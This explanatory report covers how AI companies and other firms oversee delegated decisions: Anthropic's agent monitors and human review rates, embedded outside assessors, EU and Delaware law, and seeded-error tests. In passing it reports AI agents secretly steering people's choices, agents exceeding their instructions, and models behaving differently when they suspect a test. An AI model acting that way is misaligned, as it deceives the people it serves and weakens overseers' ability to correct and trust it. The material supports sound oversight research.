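Anthropic's monitoring has two main parts. One checks agents' actions before they take effect. According to IT之家, it blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. That is over 20,000 actions, blocked without a person deciding each one. The other part reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further checks. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people look at about 50 of the most serious.

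People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Anthropic hasn't published the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the company's statement that the system flags one or two in every thousand. If it flags two, the calculation is

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week

50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%

If it flags one transcript in a thousand, the total is 100 million transcripts and people review 0.00005% of them. People review between one transcript in a million and one in two million.

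The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The weekly number of flags and the flagging rate describe the same system over a similar period.
- A short transcript counts as much as one that covers a full day of work.
- The only human review that counts is the one at the end of this process. A researcher who reads her own agent's work, or a programmer who checks its code before using it, is left out.

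The figures also cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the share for the whole company could differ. The report's summary uses a looser limit, "less than 0.01%", which also fits OpenAI's figures.

Oversight can be good even if people read only a tiny share of the transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading 50 million a week would take about 208,000 people working full time. No company could do that, and most of the transcripts are probably routine. The quality of oversight depends more on whether the automated monitors choose the right 50, and whether the people who read them recognise a serious problem.

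Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent activity, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who review the monitors' flags. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that it hadn't extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review, and OpenAI has listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. A board that heard only that people had reviewed all the most serious flags wouldn't know how many serious cases were never flagged as such.

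### The decisions people still make

Pistillo and colleagues also found that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handoff. People still set the broad direction of research. Senior staff and, at OpenAI, a board committee still make major decisions, such as whether to release a model. This finding is at least as important as the 26% for judging whether boards have lost authority.

The report's summary is more alarming than its detailed discussion. The summary infers from the rise to 26% that companies are increasingly handing off "safety assessments and deployment decisions". That doesn't follow, because people still approve the output of work that AI "leads". The body of the report describes this handoff as something that may begin soon, with some early signs. In one Anthropic project, for example, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was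 setting the direction. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more work, but it hasn't specified which ones.

The paper comes from Apollo Research, which has a professional interest in outside scrutiny because it tests the companies' monitors and is now one of OpenAI's assessors. That is a reason to check the paper's interpretation of the figures, but the figures themselves come from companies that might prefer to look careful.

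People could keep every major decision and still lose real authority over some of them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. The agents' effect depends on how often people would have chosen those options anyway. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a principal defers when she is uninformed.

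Much of what a committee could learn before a release decision now passes through AI. Agents generate test data and environments, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. Suppose an executive gives a committee a ten-page summary of the safety tests for a model it may release. If agents designed many of the tests and chose which results to highlight, the directors would be in the same position as the hiring manager who chose freely, but only from the tool's top ten. Good staff would reduce this problem by repeating some of the tests themselves, but how much of that happens before a board decision isn't public.

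### Why the companies delegate

The companies delegate mainly because human work has become the slowest part of the process. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, they could finish in a fifth of the time, though people presumably spend some of the wait thinking about what to do next.

The reward for removing people also grows as fewer human steps remain. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people do a share h of the original work at their usual speed, and AI makes the rest almost instant, the project can go at most

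1 / h

times as fast. When h falls from 0.5 to 0.4, that limit rises from 2 to 2.5. When h falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it rises from 5 to 10. The last human checks are therefore the most expensive to keep, and those are likely to include the decisions that a board cares about most.

Competition adds to the pressure, because the companies expect that an early lead could last once models help build their successors. A company that kept more human checks than its rivals might fall behind without making the industry safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies coordinate a slower pace, and Anthropic expects that its figures would change if they did.

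Safety is also a reason for some of this delegation. An automated monitor can examine millions of actions and stop one before it takes effect, which no group of human reviewers could do. Agents at several companies have recently gone beyond their instructions, so the controls don't always work, but without the monitors people would have far more activity than they could check.

### What directors are told

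Anthropic published its measurements to inform the public, outside organisations and governments. The measurements do not show what its directors receive. The board might have had the same figures months earlier, broken down by team, or might have seen them only when everyone else did. For these companies, the public record contains nothing like the UnitedHealthcare committee's minutes.

In 2024, OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. Those reports could describe a model's behavior very well and still leave out how much the company's own researchers rely on it.

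The rise to 26% is also some evidence against the idea that organisations fail to notice gradual transfers. Anthropic defined a measure, tracked it and published the result, so at least its management knew. If people with the formal authority to delegate the work approved the change, it wasn't a de facto transfer. It isn't known whether the board approved it, or whether anyone set a limit on the share.

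### Researchers inside the companies

Outside assessors could give directors information that doesn't come from management. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks.

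Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly state whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's reason for withholding information is that some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

Such access can reveal disagreements with management's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board that relied only on management's assessment could easily miss this disagreement because the overall conclusion about risk was the same.

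On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to AP (2026), its main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Pistillo and colleagues describe the finding more narrowly. They say that models' rate of improvement on well-specified tasks doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and that internal AI likely contributed.

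Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that the redactions had happened. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment. The right in its October announcement is much narrower, so the result doesn't show how those terms will work. Pistillo and colleagues add that the assessors had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but this check was dropped partway through.

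OpenAI's programme started later and gives less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

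These limits make it harder to detect a gradual change in who makes decisions. Test results can show what a system does, and policies can show what staff are supposed to do. But to learn that a team has stopped reading its agents' proposals, an assessor would probably need to hear it from a team member or see it in the team's everyday messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

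Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce staff six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

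OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. That leaves a large gap in what the public can learn, because the agents that do a company's research may be unreleased models. Outside assessors may also have to wait to publish, because OpenAI's September principles for such work include time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it also lets a company announce the repair together with the problem.

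OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see more than the public, because it is due to receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The public rarely knows of a specific document that will reach an AI company's directors without management's edits, as it does here. But Transluce will be examining how well OpenAI tests its models, so the committee will have to ask someone else if it wants to know how often researchers overrule their agents.

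## What does the law expect directors to know?

Directors probably don't break any law just by never asking how often staff overrule an AI system. In the United States, the law that covers many large companies mainly requires directors to try in good faith to stay informed. European data protection law focuses on the effect on the person concerned, and under it an AI score can count as a decision in its own right if the people who receive it nearly always follow it. A company could therefore break the rules on automated decisions even if its directors did everything company law requires.

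### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

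A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a score like this could itself be an automated decision. The answer came in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
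2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. Software produced the score, so this condition wasn't in dispute.
3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The judges concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This holds even if a loan officer signs the refusal, because the judges applied the test to the scoring, which happens before the officer acts.

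They also had a practical reason. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ might never get an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one, because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't give her one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The German court seriously doubted that German law qualified under the national-law exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

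The third condition depends on how banks behave, which can change while the software stays the same. Suppose banks refuse 60% of low-scoring applicants one year and 98% five years later. On the CJEU's reasoning, the score would probably have become a decision during those five years, although SCHUFA had done nothing new. The ruling sets no percentage, so nobody could say exactly when. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of the banks' behaviour; it did not measure that behaviour itself. In another case, the two sides might well argue mostly about that behaviour.

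The finding covers only low scores. Even if banks carefully weighed every applicant with a good score, the score would still have determined who was refused. A hiring tool that picks the shortlist before a manager reads any files works similarly.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers a tool that an employer runs itself. The gap that worried the judges arose because one company calculated the score and another used it. An employer that does both can't use that split as an excuse for failing to explain the result. But the effect on a rejected applicant is the same whoever owns the software, and the GDPR's examples include online recruitment without human intervention. The CJEU hasn't settled the point, so an employer shouldn't assume that a manager's signature takes its ranking tool outside Article 22.

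### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 22 already applies. The EU's AI Act adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, but companies don't have to meet those duties yet.

Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design and build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions.

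These articles address the right problem, but they don't require anyone to show that reviewers ever reject an output. A manager could have the training, the authority and the button, and still accept every list. The trial with physicians in Pakistan suggested that training alone may not prevent this. A careful employer could notice it while carrying out the duty to monitor, if it monitors the managers as well as the software.

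These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days before then the EU published an amendment postponing them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the same date. For AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

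An exemption also applies to some older systems. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without extra obligations unless it significantly changes the design. Managers who gradually stop questioning a tool don't change its design, so their behaviour alone presumably wouldn't end the exemption. Many companies' re-approval triggers have the same gap.

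### When a bank uses a model for something new

US bank supervisors address changes of use more directly. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on banks' statistical models, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice includes considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls.

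The guidance also covers models that matter little at first. A bank may oversee these lightly, but that oversight may include monitoring the conditions that could make them material. Whether a model is material depends partly on how significant its output is to the bank's decisions. In principle, a credit model should therefore get closer oversight as loan officers come to follow it. But as an example of how to measure that significance, the guidance gives the size of the loan portfolio, which would stay the same while the officers' habits changed.

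The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers an older credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that summarises loan applications. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, mentions a plan to ask for information about banks' use of these newer systems.

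Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that regulators removed the 2011 guidance's detailed expectations for boards and senior managers, its annual policy review, and its discussion of how to analyse overrides. Removing the discussion of overrides may matter less than it seems. The old guidance treated a high override rate as a sign that the model needed work, so a fall almost to zero would have looked like good news. Still, a bank that followed the guidance would have known its override rate.

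### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies have their legal home in Delaware, so its courts largely determine when shareholders can hold directors liable for poor oversight. The basic test comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the state's Court of Chancery, which the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can be liable on either of two grounds:

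- They completely failed to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about problems that needed their attention.

Both grounds require bad faith, which means the directors must have known they weren't doing their job. Neither a flawed effort nor gross negligence is enough. The distinction matters in practice because Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and the courts treat bad-faith oversight as disloyalty.

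In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the first ground to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. Directors have wide freedom to design a reporting system, but they must make a good-faith effort to have one for the company's central risks. A tool that ranks job applicants probably isn't mission critical at an ice-cream company, but one that settles claims could well be at an insurer.

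In the 2023 *McDonald's* case, the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, who have to watch for problems within their own area and pass serious warnings up. The defendant was the company's former head of human resources, and the complaint concerned sexual harassment among its staff. Matera notes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that this extension is still debated, and that senior officers often work closer to AI systems than the board does.

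Shareholders would therefore have a stronger case against the executive who ran the insurer's claims department, in the earlier example, than against any of its directors, because she could have seen the override rate fall. But they would still have to show bad faith, and an executive who sincerely thought the falling rate was good news probably didn't act in bad faith by leaving it out. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue, and shareholders can sue on their own only if they show that the directors can't decide impartially.

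Few of these cases reach trial. According to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, a case against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 was perhaps the first of its kind involving a public company's director to do so, 29 years after *Caremark*. But some claims do survive the early stages, as in a September 2025 example described in Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports an early 2026 ruling that ignoring clear signs of sexual misconduct at work can support claims against directors and senior officers.

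### Boeing in 2021 and in 2026

Two rulings about Boeing come unusually close to a comparison of the same board with and without good reporting. Morgan Zurn wrote both, so a change of judge doesn't explain the different results.

The first followed the two crashes involving MCAS. In September 2021, Zurn let the shareholders proceed with most of their claims because they had made a sufficient case that the directors set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes (The D&O Diary, *Del Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). The parties then settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and a series of board reforms.

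In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and hadn't put the bolts back. They hadn't recorded the removal, and nobody had inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in the Delaware Court of Chancery on 13 August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026).

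| | 2021 ruling | 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Door plug blowout, eight minor injuries |
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at full board meetings | No regular reports | Discussed at every meeting |
| Main allegation | No oversight system, then ignored warnings | Ignored warnings in the reports the board received |
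| Result | Most claims went ahead, then settled | All claims dismissed |

By 2024, the safety committee was receiving reports on specific manufacturing risks, recent incidents and their causes, and employees' safety complaints. The audit committee got an annual report on legal compliance. The shareholders filled 95 pages with items from these papers and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. To count as a red flag, an item has to reach the directors, warn them of lawbreaking or serious harm so clearly that ignoring it implies a conscious choice, and be closely connected to what later went wrong. Zurn instead called most of these items "yellow flags" about ordinary risks that management was already working on.

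Two details of the ruling matter especially for slow changes. First, reports to the board showed that workers were wrongly certifying that they had completed a step in building an aircraft, that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023, and that management's efforts had brought no meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no red flag, because the same reports described an investigation of the causes, new training and other measures. Apparently, a board can see a problem persist for years without acting in bad faith, as long as management seems to be making a real effort to fix it.

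The other detail concerns records of removed parts, the kind of record that was missing in the door-plug case. The board's papers mentioned that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and compliance notices. It later emerged that the regulator had taken numerous actions over Boeing's policy on removals, but the shareholders couldn't show that the directors had known what the notices were about. The papers therefore contained no red flag on this subject. Their vague wording protected the directors, since more specific papers might have counted as a red flag.

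That could tempt a board to prefer vague reports, but the ruling also gives directors some reason to ask for more detail. Zurn warned that the shareholders' theory risked turning the "volume and depth" of Boeing's reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Directors don't become liable merely because they ask for an override rate and receive it, but they do have to respond if it clearly shows something illegal.

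The comparison is limited evidence of what reporting achieves, because the accidents were very different and the shareholders in the second case didn't argue that Boeing lacked a reporting system. Both rulings also came before any trial, so nobody had tested the evidence. In 2021, Zurn decided only that the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. Law firms differ somewhat on the second ruling. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) presents it as a clarification of an already high bar, while Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, think it may have raised the bar.

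Neither ruling addresses whether the reports were good enough to prevent the accident. Boeing's directors heard about safety at every meeting, but the bolts were still missing. The courts judged the directors on their effort. That is a reasonable way to decide who should pay damages, but it makes a court victory weak evidence that a board's oversight worked.

### A transfer that raises no red flag

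No Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about the oversight of AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), and none seems to have done so since. The Court of Chancery has dealt with AI in other kinds of case, including a dispute about false claims for a company's AI product (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026).

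The general rules would probably protect the directors of the insurer whose tool gradually took over claims decisions. As Matera notes, a board can't consciously disregard a warning sign that never appears. The directors' committee met every quarter, and nothing in the report it read suggested a problem.

The directors might avoid liability even if they had seen the override rate fall from 18% to 2%, because management could have attributed the fall to a better tool. Delaware courts also distinguish legal risk from business risk, which they leave almost entirely to directors. Business risk includes questions such as how much a company should spend on checking its own work. On that view, deciding to pay for fewer hours of review is like Boeing's decision about how many aircraft to build each month.

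The answer could change if the law requires a person to make the decision. Medicare's rules, for instance, require an insurer to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. If directors of such an insurer learned that reviewers were approving nearly every output unread, the same 2% might be evidence of lawbreaking, which directors have no discretion to allow. The SCHUFA ruling has a similar effect in Europe, because a score can come under Article 22 as lenders rely on it more. A board therefore needs to know which of its company's AI uses legally require human judgement, because drift that would otherwise be a business matter is a legal violation in those uses.

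### Reliance that nobody reassesses

Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) also makes the best case for holding a board liable when no warning has reached it. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on competent experts, officers and vendors, but not blindly. Matera argues that this reliance has to be informed and that the board has to reconsider it from time to time. A board that adopts an AI system to monitor critical risks, delegates everything and never reviews the arrangement may get little protection from its formal reliance.

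On this argument, directors should watch for signs that the monitoring itself has stopped working. Matera's examples include worsening model performance, a rate of alerts that stays stable for no clear reason, and results that don't match what regulators or whistleblowers report. UnitedHealthcare's appeals could be another example. A director who saw that the company reversed nearly all the nursing-facility denials that people appealed would have had good reason to ask how it was making the original decisions, though the figure wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the law.

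The precedents support this argument less well than Matera suggests. Matera describes *Stone v. Ritter* as a case decided on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the directors won. Matera also wrote the article in March 2026, five months before the door-plug ruling. That ruling treated three years without meaningful improvement in false certifications as only a yellow flag, so a court probably wouldn't treat an unexplained flat line on a chart of alerts as a red flag.

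The argument is also mainly about AI that looks for problems, such as software that screens transactions for fraud or filters complaints before they reach the board. It fits Anthropic's automated monitors better than a tool that proposes insurance payments, because when a monitor fails, the board loses the warnings that would have revealed the failure, while customers may still complain if a claims tool fails.

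Matera's argument is strongest where a board has stopped overseeing a tool altogether. Suppose the insurer's directors approved the claims tool once and never put it on an agenda again, although nearly every payment the company made depended on it. Shareholders could argue, without having to find a red flag, that the board had no system for overseeing a mission-critical risk. Boeing's shareholders made the same argument about its board's oversight before the first crash. A quarterly report on the tool would make that claim much harder to win, even if the report left out the override rate.

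## How could a board detect the transfer, and at what cost?

The insurer's directors could probably meet their legal duty without ever seeing an override rate. If they asked for it, the rate alone would not show them how well reviewers catch the tool's errors. Reviewers now change 2% of the 6,000 payments they check each quarter, or 120. Careful reviewers checking a very good tool could produce that rate, but so could careless reviewers checking a much worse one.

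| | Careful reviewers, good tool | Careless reviewers, worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the tool gets wrong | 120 (2%) | 480 (8%) |
| Share of those errors that reviewers catch | 100% | 25% |
| Payments that reviewers change | 120 (2%) | 120 (2%) |
| Errors that reach customers | 0 | 360 (6%) |

The table assumes that reviewers change only wrong payments. More generally, suppose the tool is wrong in a share q of cases, reviewers catch a share c of those errors, and they also change a share f of the payments that were right. The override rate is then

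q × c + (1 − q) × f

The override rate alone can't reveal all three. A 2% rate could even mean that the tool is never wrong and reviewers wrongly change one correct payment in 50. A low or high rate therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are deferring to the tool or checking its work carefully.

Other easy measures can mislead too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A board that tracked review times and reviewers' confidence would have thought oversight had improved.

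### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures c directly. Someone who knows the right answers puts wrong ones among real cases and counts how many the reviewers correct. At the insurer, it could work like this:

1. Internal audit takes 200 old claims whose correct payment it has established, and gives each one a wrong proposal of a kind the tool has really produced.
2. It feeds them into the reviewers' normal queues over the quarter, disguised as new claims.
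3. The software stops each planted claim after the reviewer's decision, so that no wrong payment goes out.
4. Internal audit reports the share that reviewers missed straight to the board committee, without going through the claims department.

If reviewers miss 150 of the 200, the miss rate is 75%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence, is about 6 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06

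If reviewers catch 25% of errors and change 2% of payments, the tool is probably wrong in about 8% of cases. About 360 errors a quarter would then reach customers, or between 270 and 510 given the test's margin of error. If the reviewers had caught all 200 planted errors, the same 2% override rate would have suggested that the tool made few errors and that few, if any, reached customers.

This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers leave correct payments alone. If the planted errors are easier to spot, reviewers catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones, and more than 360 get through. Internal audit can check the second assumption by also planting claims with correct proposals, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

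### The airport precedent

Airports have run tests like this for many years. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener sees something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted a picture.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people check.

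The scores still overstated screeners' performance, because screeners detected a larger share of projected images than of real items. An earlier study at an international airport found that about a third of the images looked unrealistic to screeners. Average scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. The insurer would similarly need new errors for each test.

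It also takes many tests to judge one person. The study found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a first indication, but an average of 214 were needed for decisions with consequences for the screener. If the insurer has 20 reviewers, its 200 planted errors are enough to judge the department, but at ten per reviewer they are far too few to judge any individual.

Testing can change the behaviour it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so a permanent programme of planted threats may keep screeners alert by making threats less rare. A single announced test of claims reviewers, however, might measure their work when they are being more careful than usual. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests of this kind probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

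Something like this happened at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes how, at 40 airports, a contractor repeated the covert tests that local TSA staff had been running. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and the TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably been too high. Several airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

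The TSA then set up headquarters teams to repeat some of the local tests. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* (2019) found that local tests at passenger checkpoints still produced higher detection rates than the headquarters tests, by more than the TSA's rules allowed. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener told the auditors that officials used the same bag every time. The TSA was reporting the local results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. An insurer's board could receive an equally flattering figure if the claims department ran its own tests.

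### Errors that nobody can see in the output

Seeded-error tests work best when the error appears in the document under review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, separates errors that are present in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a binding precedent that the tool missed. A reviewer can check a citation against the record but has to redo the research to find a missing precedent.

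AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, so the figures are more useful for comparing the systems than for predicting their performance.

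For the hiring tool, omissions matter most. If internal audit plants an excellent applicant whom the tool ranks 60th, and the manager sees only the top ten, she will miss that applicant however carefully she reads. A miss rate of 100% would show the board that the tool controls who is excluded, and that telling managers to pay more attention wouldn't help.

### Other ways to follow the decision

Seeded-error tests measure how well people check, but they don't show which decisions a tool has come to influence or who changed its settings. Several other methods could, but most are proposals, and the evidence for them is much weaker than for the airport tests.

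| Method | Who does the work | What the board receives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of decisions | The head of each business unit | Decisions in which AI has a larger role than at approval | Proposal |
| Functional continuity review | Someone outside the project team | Whether each major system still does the job the committee approved | Proposal |
| Re-approval triggers and expiry dates | The system's owner reports changes; the management AI committee decides | Approvals that have lapsed or reopened | Proposal |
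| Log of permissions and thresholds | The IT department | Changes that removed cases from human review, and how many cases | Can date a change, but not a change of habit |
| Case sampling | Internal audit | The error rate, including in cases nobody reviewed | Established in auditing; a simulation for AI |
| Direct channel for staff | Reviewers write to internal audit | Reports in the reviewers' own words | Mostly examples |
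| Reserved decisions | The board adopts a list; management reports breaches | Every breach, and the results of planted bad proposals | Proposal |

#### Registers and continuity reviews

A register of decisions would have an entry for each decision, such as who gets an interview, while an AI inventory has one for each system. Each entry in the register would name every AI tool that affects the decision and the person who is supposed to make it, and would record how often the outcome follows the tool's output. If one tool drafts the job criteria and another ranks the applicants, the inventory lists them separately and each looks harmless, but the register would list both under the same decision. Erpenbach similarly recommends that boards require reports on the decisions a system currently influences, as well as on its technical specification.

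*The Authority Resolution Framework* proposes a score for the gap between an organisation's written account of who decides and what happens in practice. Analysts would compare decision logs with the official rules, map who influences whom, interview staff, and audit who sets each AI agent's goals and permissions. The score would count only if business, technical and governance staff each confirmed it independently, which would make it harder for a project's owner to report a flattering number. Nobody has tried the method yet, and the paper describes it as a research agenda.

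Erpenbach's "functional continuity review" is simpler. A reviewer periodically asks what a system does now and who relies on it, and records whether it still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the committee approved it. At the insurer, this would mean comparing the share of outputs that stand now, 98.8%, with the 82% that stood at approval. The review would work only if the reviewer had that data, because the claims executive, if simply asked whether anything had changed, could honestly say no.

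#### Triggers, expiry dates and logs

Erpenbach would also treat important model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software as events that may reopen an approval. These re-approval triggers would detect many changes to the technology. To detect a change in reviewers' habits, the committee would have to add numerical triggers, such as a rise of five percentage points since approval in the share of outputs that reviewers let stand, or a halving of the time per review.

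An expiry date works even when nobody notices a change. If approval lapses after 12 months, the people who want to keep the tool have to explain how they use it. But the company may depend on the tool so heavily by then that the committee renews the approval automatically. A committee could make expiry less drastic by letting the tool continue with reduced authority. For instance, the insurer's tool might go back to recommending payments until the committee reviews it.

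A log of settings is cheap because most software can keep one. The IT department would record who changed a threshold or permission, who approved it and how many cases it affected. At the insurer, the log would have shown the new threshold but not the change in reviewers' habits.

For numerical decisions, an organisation could make the AI's authority itself a setting. In the policy proposed by *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, the final figure is

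α × (AI's figure) + (1 − α) × (reference figure)

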